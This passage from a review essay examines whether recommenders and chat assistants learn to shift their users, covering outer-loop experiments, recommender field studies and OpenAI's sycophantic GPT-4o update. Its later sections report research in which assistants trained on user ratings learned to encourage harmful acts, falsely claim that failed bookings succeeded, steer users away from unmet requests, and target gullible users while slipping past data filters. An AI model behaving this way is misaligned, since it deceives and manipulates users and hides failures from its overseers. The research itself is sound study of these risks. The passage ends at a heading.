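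Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and score 0, and an outer loop that selects among them after every step. One learner switches to defecting and scores ½, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step the copy scores ½, because it replaced a learner that had cooperated, but the original defector scores −½. By the reward table, defecting raises a learner's score for only one step, so both defectors score −½ on the step after that. The three cooperators still score 0, so the outer loop begins to replace the defectors with copies of the cooperators.

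The control experiment for this mechanism had no outer loop. It used *Q-learning*, which estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The learner ignored all future reward and acted at random one time in ten. If each action had followed defection and cooperation equally often, the learner's estimates would be the column averages in the table, 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, and it would correctly prefer to defect. But when a learner mostly repeats itself, its estimate for defecting comes mostly from steps that follow defection (−½), and its estimate for cooperating comes mostly from steps that follow cooperation (0). The two estimates can then end up almost equal.

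In three of the five runs in Krueger and colleagues' main results, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In those failures, both estimates hovered around −0.07. This is consistent with the cooperation rate, since a learner that cooperates a fraction p of the time averages −(1 − p)/2 per step, and an average of −0.07 means cooperating on about 86% of steps.

The rate of three in five is too high. In a larger set of 30 runs, 10 failed. Every run also began with a planted memory of being punished for defecting and a first step that followed cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the Q-learner always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner with no regard for the future can get stuck in far-sighted behaviour, but it does not estimate how often ordinary systems do.

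### Later work on Q-learners

Economists have since studied the same effect because they worry that pricing programs may learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers, which amounts to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma between firms. Their setup closely resembles the test, except that their learners face a separate opponent instead of their own past.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain mathematically why simple Q-learners cooperate even though they keep no record of past moves and cannot learn to punish a defector. While both cooperate, each occasionally tries defecting, gains from it and raises its estimate of defection's value. Soon one switches to defection, then the other does, and joint defection lowers that estimate again. Neither has tried cooperation much in the meantime, so their estimates of its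 value still date from when both cooperated. Cooperation then looks better again, and the cycle restarts.

This supports the correlation mechanism and identifies a condition for it: the learner updates its estimates of rarely used actions more slowly than those of common ones. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms which update every action's estimate at the same speed avoid the trap. This suggests that changing how the learner updates could fix the problem, although that requires knowing what the untried action would have earned.

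It is less clear whether the cooperation lasts. Krueger and colleagues extended their runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps and the cooperation persisted, but they had no proof that it would continue. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) gives some reason for doubt, as its subtitle describes such cooperation as "sure to fail, slow to fall". It also finds that the continuous-time approximation used by Banchio and Mantegazza can diverge from simulations, because real learners adjust in steps of finite size. In its simulations, cooperation emerged for a much narrower range of payoffs when the learning rate was 0.005 instead of 0.05.

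Learners with a little memory may do better. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study pairs of learners that remember the previous round and never stop experimenting. The learners keep switching strategies, but for some payoffs and settings they spend more time on cooperative strategies than on competitive ones. However, these learners do count future reward, so the result is better evidence about how long cooperation can survive constant experimenting than about short-sighted training.

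For a system that people use, a failure that fades slowly may matter as much as a permanent one, because a policy that exploits its influence for 50,000 interactions could change many users before it disappears.

### The simulated news recommender

The two tests are simple enough that a learner easily picks up an incentive once training reveals it. To see whether this also happens in a more realistic task, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. The network is trained only to predict the click.

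The user's type then becomes more likely to return, by an amount that depends on its interest in the top article (covariate shift). It also becomes more interested in that article's topic and less interested in others (concept shift). The simulation therefore has drift built in, and the experiment tests only whether an outer loop adds to it.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders in each, once with population-based training and once without, using matching random seeds. Population-based training added an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten steps. With it, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. The mix usually collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

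A more accurate recommender might cause more drift because it shows people more of what they already like, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two groups at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused less drift than the others. Above 60%, they caused more, which suggests that only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because accuracy in this simulation is partly a result of drift. Users whose tastes have narrowed are easier to predict.

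Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, later provided stronger evidence by changing only what the outer loop rewarded. They reran the simulation with 100 random seeds. In one version, the outer loop scored each recommender as if users still had their original interests, so changing those interests did not improve a recommender's ranking. Drift fell with no meaningful loss of accuracy, so part of the original drift must have come from the incentive. Removing the incentive could not eliminate all drift, because these simulated users grow fonder of whatever they see, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some.

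### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. It trains N learners in N copies of the same environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve its surroundings, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses half a point and gives its successor a full point. Because the outer loop ranks learners against each other, the cooperator hurts its own chances both by lowering its own score and by raising a rival's. Swapping reduced bad behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where cooperation still reached as much as 20%. Swapping also stopped every Q-learner from settling into cooperation, because it broke the link between a learner's present action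 and the state it found.

Context swapping, which rotates learners among environments, did not work in the news recommender. Krueger and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to drift with population-based training and mainly slowed learning without it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners remain interchangeable because every environment has the same two states and the same rewards. The news sites begin with identical users but grow apart as each group's tastes change, so a recommender that suits one site may be wrong for the next.

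Farquhar and colleagues found that, over a longer run, swapping led to more drift than not swapping. It reduced drift at first, but only because the constant moves slowed the recommenders' learning. The variety of users eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and a more accurate recommender shows each type of user the same topic more often, which in this simulation moves their tastes further. Even in theory, swapping only weakens the incentive in a long process, because every learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced.

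Context swapping faces a more basic obstacle with real users. It assumes that what happens in one copy does not affect the others, and nobody can make identical copies of a news audience.

### Outer loops around chat assistants

A chat assistant also passes through a kind of outer loop when its developer decides which version to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. Over about a year, the company released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its model GPT-4o. It often tested many small training changes separately before combining them into one candidate. It then tried the candidate on a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares versions by giving them to different people. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

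Before OpenAI released its April 2025 update, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, then withdrew it days later because the model was excessively flattering. The update had also added users' thumbs ratings to the training reward, so user approval both shaped individual answers and helped OpenAI choose between finished versions.

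Measures of use matter more here than ratings because they can reflect effects that build over many conversations. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected to the model, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, also covering the investigation, says that daily and weekly return rates became the main measures of success.

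A return rate covers days or weeks, while the training reward may cover only one answer. If a version led people to rely on it, or to bring it more of the requests it handles well, its return rate could rise even though no single answer was rewarded for that effect. The return rate thus introduces the longer time scale that revealed the incentive in the prisoner's dilemma. If each person in an A/B test also stays with one version throughout, the test does the opposite of context swapping, because each version benefits from its own influence.

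Release decisions can also work against bad behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, treats testing and release as a selection pressure on top of reinforcement learning, one that often conflicts with the training reward. Developers can reject a model that earned high reward in ways they dislike, as OpenAI eventually did. But the essay warns that repeated testing and retraining may produce models that do well on the tests without having the intended motives.

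The outer loop around a chat assistant is also much weaker than the one in the experiments. Population-based training could replace a fifth of its learners after every step, while a company makes relatively few release decisions, and each choice to launch or withhold a candidate provides at most one bit of information. But every candidate has already been trained on human approval, so even a few choices might favour a tendency that this training had produced. OpenAI's account is evidence of selection on user behaviour but not of drift, because it includes no measurements of whether users' later requests changed.

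## Do recommender systems change what people want?

For recommender systems, researchers have measured whether users change, both in laboratories and on live platforms.

In *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about the dangers of advanced AI, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks not only finds items people like but also changes the people "so that they become more predictable", because it can then more reliably choose items they will click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

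In a 2021 blog post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Zach Freitas-Groff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do. Changing people is hard, so any accuracy gained that way would probably be hard to distinguish from random noise and the larger gains from showing people what they already like. Freitas-Groff also distinguishes changed preferences from new information. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel through a recommendation may watch many of its videos, and so become easier to predict, while wanting the same things as before.

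To meet the three-part test for drift, Russell needs evidence that people's preferences changed, that the algorithm changed them, and that the change made people easier to predict. He also claims that the algorithm learns to make people more predictable because this earns more clicks. That explanation is harder to support because most recommenders in use count only the next click, but people's preferences could drift even if it is wrong.

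### A loop that needs no incentive

A recommender with nothing to gain from influence can still pull people towards whatever it shows them, provided that they come to like what they see. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a simple model of this. A list of numbers, p, describes a person's tastes, with one number for each kind of content, and a similar list, q, describes an item. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1. The person's liking for the item, or *affinity*, is p·q, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. It runs from −1 to 1. Each time the person sees an item, their tastes change by

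p̃ₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η(pₜ·qₜ)qₜ

The model then rescales the new list so that the squares of its numbers again add up to 1. The step size η sets how far one item can move the person's tastes. Their tastes move towards an item they like and away from one they dislike.

Suppose a reader's liking is 0.6 for politics and 0.8 for cooking, and a site shows them only politics, with η = 0.5. After one article, politics rises to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, while cooking stays at 0.8. Rescaling means dividing both by √(0.9² + 0.8²), which is about 1.20, and this gives 0.75 and 0.66. Repeating the step gives:

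| Politics articles seen | Liking for politics | Liking for cooking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The site has shown the reader politics, their less favoured subject, three times, and they now like it more than they originally liked cooking. A reader who started at −0.6 for politics would instead move to −0.75, −0.86 and −0.93. Earlier researchers had used the same rule to demonstrate how showing everyone the same content can split a population into two camps.

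Each article divides the ratio of cooking to politics by 1 + η, so the reader's tastes approach pure politics exponentially fast. (For a constant step size, the formula in Dean and Morgenstern's main proposition has half the correct exponent, but their proof gives the correct one.) If each article moves the reader less than the one before, their tastes still approach pure politics, but more slowly.

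In this model, a system can earn high ratings very easily, just by finding something the reader likes a little and continuing to show it. It doesn't need a long horizon or an outer loop. A system that always picked the reader's current favourite would start with cooking and turn them into someone who wants almost nothing else.

Keeping the reader's tastes steady takes more care. In this example, alternating the two subjects works because each cooking article undoes the effect of one politics article. Affinity then averages about 0.63, whereas with only cooking articles it starts at 0.80 and climbs. Dean and Morgenstern give a method for finding such mixtures when the available content is varied enough. Carroll and colleagues instead tried penalising preference shifts during training.

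Dean and Morgenstern assume that people grow fonder of what they like, and they prove what follows from that assumption. But they also cite evidence that people tire of similar content, which would push tastes the other way. In their model, original tastes can fade completely, whereas the passive user in the opinion model described earlier always kept some weight on their starting view.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

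A feedback loop can also arise through the training data without changing anyone's tastes. People can click only on what they see, so a recommender collects little data about anything it doesn't show.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated the feedback loop between a recommender and its users, using the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. The simulated shoppers choose some items from the recommender's list and the rest from items they already know about. The recommender periodically retrains on what they buy. In the simulation, this loop spread individual shoppers' purchases more evenly across items, mostly for medium and heavy buyers, but concentrated total sales on a few popular products.

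Four months later, the same group revised the finding about individuals in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), using data on 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. People with higher adoption rates could still end up with more varied consumption than people with lower ones. But at any fixed adoption rate, each person's variety fell as the simulation ran, whichever recommender they used. The group concludes that the earlier gains in variety were illusory.

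That conclusion goes too far as a claim about what the recommender caused. Comparing adoption rates is the closest the simulation comes to comparing people with and without the recommender, and by that comparison the recommender broadened their choices. The decline in variety over time may have another cause, since Barlacchi and colleagues report that the adoption rate mainly affects the level of variety and has little effect on its trend. Their rule for independent choices also encourages repetition, because 40% of the items a simulated person considers come from their own past favourites and another 40% from general bestsellers.

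In either case, the results concern what people consume. The simulation cannot show whether a recommender changes what they want, because the formula it uses in place of people's tastes scores items largely by popularity.

### Showing people a predicted rating

Laboratory experiments come closer to measuring preferences. For *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, a 2011 workshop paper, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues had 206 people watch the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rate it from 1 to 5 stars. Before rating it, most participants saw the score a recommender had supposedly predicted they would give, either 1.5 or 4.5. The researchers had invented these scores and assigned them at random. A control group of 29 saw no score.

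People's ratings moved towards the score they had seen. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the journal version of this work, reports that the size of the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were doing more than repeating the score.

The same group later measured the effect with films, songs and jokes. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a 2022 review of these experiments by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, reports an effect of about 0.35 stars for each star they shifted the prediction. People who could name their own price for a song also offered almost 20% more for each extra star in its predicted rating, even after sampling it.

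A recommender looks more accurate than it is when its predictions influence the ratings used to judge it. Suppose someone would have given a film 3 stars, and the system predicts 4. If seeing the prediction pulls their rating up to 3.35, the system's measured error falls from 1 star to 0.65, even though its prediction hasn't improved. The system then trains on the altered rating as if it were the person's independent opinion.

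This is the clearest evidence that people move towards what suits the system, but it may not be evidence of drift. Adomavicius and colleagues note that researchers have hardly tested whether the effect lasts even a day. It is also unclear whether people enjoyed the programme more or only reported that they did. The effect on how much people are willing to pay suggests that more than their ratings changed, but they also decide what they would pay just after seeing the prediction.

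The anchoring effect also seems to depend on showing people a predicted rating. Adomavicius and colleagues found no discernible effect on later ratings when they showed people lists of their top recommendations without predicted ratings. Social media feeds usually order posts without displaying a predicted rating, so the anchoring results may provide little evidence about them.

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people a simulated version of Reddit's page of popular posts, with the same posts in different orders. Posts lower on the page received about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely gave position as a reason for their choices. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or good people thought the posts were.

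### Films that people had not yet seen

A recommendation can also change what people expect to like. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, studied this on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by university researchers. For each of more than 1,000 users, they randomly divided the site's top 750 recommendations into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. They asked users about films in the first and second groups, and left the third alone. Asking about the second group brought those films to mind without recommending them, while asking about the first let them see how users' expectations changed.

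Over six months, users watched about 1.2% of the films that the researchers neither asked them about nor let the site recommend, 1.4% of those they were only asked about, and 3.0% of those the site could recommend. Bringing a film to mind therefore explains little of the effect of recommending it.

The rest seems to come largely from changed beliefs. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It also prompted them to find out more. They opened the details page for about 5.7% of recommended films, compared with 1.2% of the others.

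Freitas-Groff's distinction applies here, because these users changed their minds about which films they would enjoy, which is different from changing what they enjoy in a film. The two would be hard to tell apart from viewing records alone. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make the same point about media use in general: repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, earlier exposure or both.

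New information can still have lasting effects. Aridor and colleagues found that watching a film also taught people what to expect from similar ones, although a recommendation alone did not. People are more likely to watch films when they are less uncertain about them, so a system's early recommendations could narrow someone's later viewing while their tastes stay the same. The experiment didn't test whether this made users easier to serve. Because the films were randomly divided into three groups, the site predicted that each user would like the films in each group about equally.

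### The bedtime reminder that kept people awake

A rise in engagement can also mean that the recommender has learned something about its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

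The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. If they were on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of the reminders until one appeared in their feed. The campaign therefore directly changed at most one recommendation for a user who typically saw about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the campaign group used the app 14.75% more in the early hours and 2.18% more overall. These averages cover the whole group, but only 18% of its members received a reminder, as did 2% of the comparison group. Among people who received one because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%.

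The effects outlasted the campaign. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender data it would not otherwise have collected. If the recommender had underestimated someone's interest in celebrity videos, it would rarely have shown them any, so it would have had little chance to correct the mistake. The reminder provided that chance, and the recommender then changed the rest of the person's feed.

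Several results fit this account. After the campaign, the feeds contained more videos from categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content. Games rose by about 4% relative to their usual share, while books fell by about 2%. People also watched a larger proportion of the videos they were offered in almost every category, and the increase was not clearly largest in celebrity-related ones. This points more to the system choosing better individual videos than to people developing a new taste for celebrities. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

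Other results fit Luo and colleagues' theory less well. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, well below the increase for games. Luo and colleagues argue that people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos responded most, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Staying up later could also have changed the mix of videos people watched, if they watch different things at 3 a.m. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that people became more attached to the platform in general.

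If their main explanation is right, the system adapted to its users instead of steering them towards what it already handled well. This supports Freitas-Groff's suspicion that recommenders have more to gain from discovering existing preferences than from creating new ones. The result is still not reassuring about users' welfare, because the campaign kept people up when it was meant to get them to go to bed.

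### Feeds and political opinions

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that most earlier experiments on feed algorithms and politics found no effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, describes two related experiments. Researchers showed people less content from politically like-minded sources in one and fewer reshared posts in the other, but neither change reduced polarisation.

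In all these experiments, the algorithm may have influenced people before researchers changed their feeds. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that the algorithm's earlier recommendations may have shaped whom people follow, and a temporary change to the feed does not undo that. A chronological feed can also include posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared. Finding no effect from switching an algorithm off therefore doesn't show that switching it on had no effect.

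Gauthier and colleagues tested both changes on X in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% of their participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers assigned everyone to one of the two feeds at random and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
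|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | −0.004 | 0.002 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. The changes in opinion are small but noticeable. People who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

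Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed people about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it also began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. This could explain the asymmetry, because people still follow the same accounts after they turn the algorithm off. It would also be a form of lock-in, since the algorithm's past recommendations would continue to shape their feeds.

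Gauthier and colleagues infer this persistence from two different groups of people. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the experiment does not show how long a newly changed opinion lasts. The effects of switching it on were estimated from only about 1,200 participants, all of whom had previously used the chronological feed and may differ from other users in ways the survey missed. These effects also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

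Of the outcomes these field experiments measured, policy priorities are probably the closest to preferences, but a change in beliefs could explain even this result. Someone who sees more posts about crime may rank crime higher because they now think it is more common, without caring any more about safety.

The results offer only limited support for Russell's account of political change. The algorithm changed opinions on current issues, but over seven weeks it did not make people more partisan or more hostile to the other side. Gauthier and colleagues point out that these attitudes are slow to change, but in another experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to re-rank posts expressing partisan animosity, and this affected users' hostility toward the other party.

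A feed may also be able to keep users engaged without polarising them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 social media users in 2024, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Its subtitle gives the main result as reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". If that result holds more widely, training an algorithm on engagement is less likely to make it polarise people than Russell supposes.

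The timing of an experiment may also matter. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed in many months. Engagement rose in about a third of those months, whereas it fell slightly in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Results from one summer on X may not apply to other years or platforms.

### Whether anyone became easier to serve

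All the experiments with people used random assignment, so they give good evidence of cause. They give weaker evidence about whether preferences changed and whether people moved towards what the system serves most easily.

| Experiment | What changed | Did preferences change? | Did people become easier to serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Ratings and the prices people offered | Possibly, but perhaps briefly | Their ratings moved towards the prediction |
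| Chan and Saha | Which posts people engaged with | Their judgements of the posts did not | Not measured |
| Aridor and colleagues | Films watched and expectations about them | Not shown | Expectations moved towards the prediction |
| Luo and colleagues | Time spent on the app and the content of feeds | Not measured directly | More likely, the system got better at serving them |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Accounts followed and opinions on current issues | Possibly, in policy priorities | Not measured |

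People who switched to X's algorithm used the platform more, but this does not show that they had become easier to serve, because the algorithm also showed them more popular posts, which they might have preferred from the start. To test whether the people themselves had changed, researchers would have to hold the recommender fixed. They could save a copy at the beginning, then check at the end whether it predicted clicks more accurately for people who had used the algorithmic feed than for people who had not. None of the field experiments included such a test, so they do not directly support Russell's central claim that recommenders make people more predictable.

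## Chat assistants trained on user feedback that steer the user

The field experiments on recommenders measured effects on users but could not show whether the algorithm had learned to cause them. Evidence of such learning is stronger for chat assistants. Researchers have observed models learning to influence the users who rate them, although the users were simulated in the main experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Developers have since described milder cases in products that people use.

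### How a thumbs-up changes a model

Paid annotators usually compare two answers to the same request. Users rarely do this, but many rate the one answer they received with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, at no cost to the developer. Developers can use these ratings to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how likely an answer is to get a thumbs-up, and then train the assistant to write answers with high predictions. They can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly to give more answers like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down. Williams and colleagues did this with a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization.

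The rating comes after the answer has affected the reader, which leaves room for feedback gaming. Annotators can be influenced too, but an assistant usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and some assistants keep notes on them between conversations. Training on user feedback can therefore reward an assistant for influencing different people in different ways.

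### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another copy played the user and rated the assistant's answers from 1 to 10, though in one setting OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings. Each conversation began from one of about 128,000 situations written by a third model.

In each round of training, the assistant held a batch of conversations. The researchers treated the highest-rated 1/16 as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated 1/16 as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both, and used the updated version in the next round. They continued until ratings stopped rising. The main experiments had a horizon of only one or two answers.

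| Setting | The simulated user | What raised the ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble or steal | Support for the wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
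| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Before training, the model rarely behaved badly outside the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. This was surprising because the method could reinforce only answers the model happened to produce, and the model's safety training might have made harmful ones too rare to matter. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained assistant called this a temporary loan and explained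 how to hide it.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy model to write its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even though its training had included no written reasoning. They call this motivated reasoning, but caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

They chose the term "feedback gaming" because they reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in values. Their simulated users existed only for a short conversation, so the experiment could not produce drift, but it could test whether training produces the kind of steering that might cause drift in people.

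### The booking that always fails

In the booking setting, a user might ask for three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The assistant calls its booking tool and gets an error message, which the user cannot see. If the assistant admits the failure, the user tends to give it a low rating.

The assistant learned three ways around this in training. It might claim to have made the booking. It might act as if it had not yet tried, for example by asking for more details. Or it might cast doubt on the plan by asking whether the user really wants to go to New York in this weather.

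If the assistant falsely claims to have booked the tickets, the user still wants them and will eventually discover that they don't exist. If it instead talks the user out of the trip, it no longer has a task to fail at, and the user may never learn that the booking tool was broken. Of everything the models learned, this comes closest to drift toward the easily served, because the assistant moves the user away from a request it cannot meet. It would become drift if real users then stopped asking for bookings or stopped wanting the trips.

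The short horizon did not prevent this. Admitting failure already gets a low rating, so discouraging the user instead can improve the rating immediately.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

Many people would not want a chatbot to encourage them to drink, so Williams and colleagues divided their therapy users into "gameable" ones, who rated such encouragement highly, and others who preferred sound advice. The assistant saw notes on each user's character that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly.

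To see why training favours this, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| What the assistant does | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

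The selective policy scores best, but only a tenth of a point above honest advice. A developer watching the average score would hardly notice the difference, and in the real experiment, standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the behaviour either.

In further tests, half the users were gullible, or "gameable", and the researchers varied the clues to who they were. Without the notes on character, the assistant could still tell the two groups apart from what users wrote, although it needed a second exchange when the clues were subtle. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to rely on their later replies and made more mistakes, giving harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

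In another test, the assistant's notes distinguished users only by favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned to target the gameable users faster than it had when the notes called them gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had initially made the safety-trained model more careful. Removing sensitive traits from an assistant's notes is therefore unlikely to prevent targeting, because any detail that predicts how a user rates answers can take their place.

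### Filtering the training data

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and discard any in which the assistant behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that followed a list of principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

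In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from learning to claim false successes, but it learned to discourage users from booking instead. A question about the weather in New York looks like ordinary advice, and the filter often failed to flag such steering as harmful. The steering is harder to catch than a false claim of success, which the user would probably have discovered.

The filter was better at detecting harm in the therapy and political conversations, where the assistant's behaviour was more blatant. But the assistant still learned to behave harmfully in those conversations from borderline examples that the filter let through.

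The researchers also mixed in safety data from two public collections of judgements about which answers are harmful. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the training material.

### How much depends on the simulation

The experiments had no human users, and some of the rewards were contrived. The booking tool never worked, and in the advice setting users who tried something harmful went on to enjoy it. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does, and that a small minority of exploitable users is enough for it to emerge.

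That reply is fair, but a minority of real users may be harder to learn from than the simulated minority. In the experiment, the simulated users rated every answer, and the researchers picked out the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Real users rate few answers, and for many different reasons, so noise might hide a pattern confined to 2% of them. However, a large product collects far more ratings than the experiment did.

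Some evidence suggests that real people reward answers that may not be good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had rated. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have actually adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values because of the assistant, often with regret.

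This suggests that users give harmful influence low ratings mainly when they notice it. It does not show that the influence caused the thumbs-up, because each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Williams and colleagues cite a more direct test, an experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human approval led models to mislead real evaluators about whether the models' answers were correct.

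Model size does not seem to explain the results. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, and harmful behaviour increased in these too. The largest has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with Llama's 8 billion. All of these models are small by current standards, but the assistants in the commercial cases below were more capable.

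The experimental results fit the theory least well on the effect of longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests that longer horizons let a system learn slower kinds of influence, but when Williams and colleagues tried exploratory runs of up to ten exchanges, they found no significant increase in harmful behaviour over runs of one or two. They blame their training method, which became unstable in long conversations, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. They may be right, but runs with unstable training are not evidence for or against an effect of longer horizons. The harmful behaviour they did demonstrate does not require long-term planning.

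### Flattery in ChatGPT

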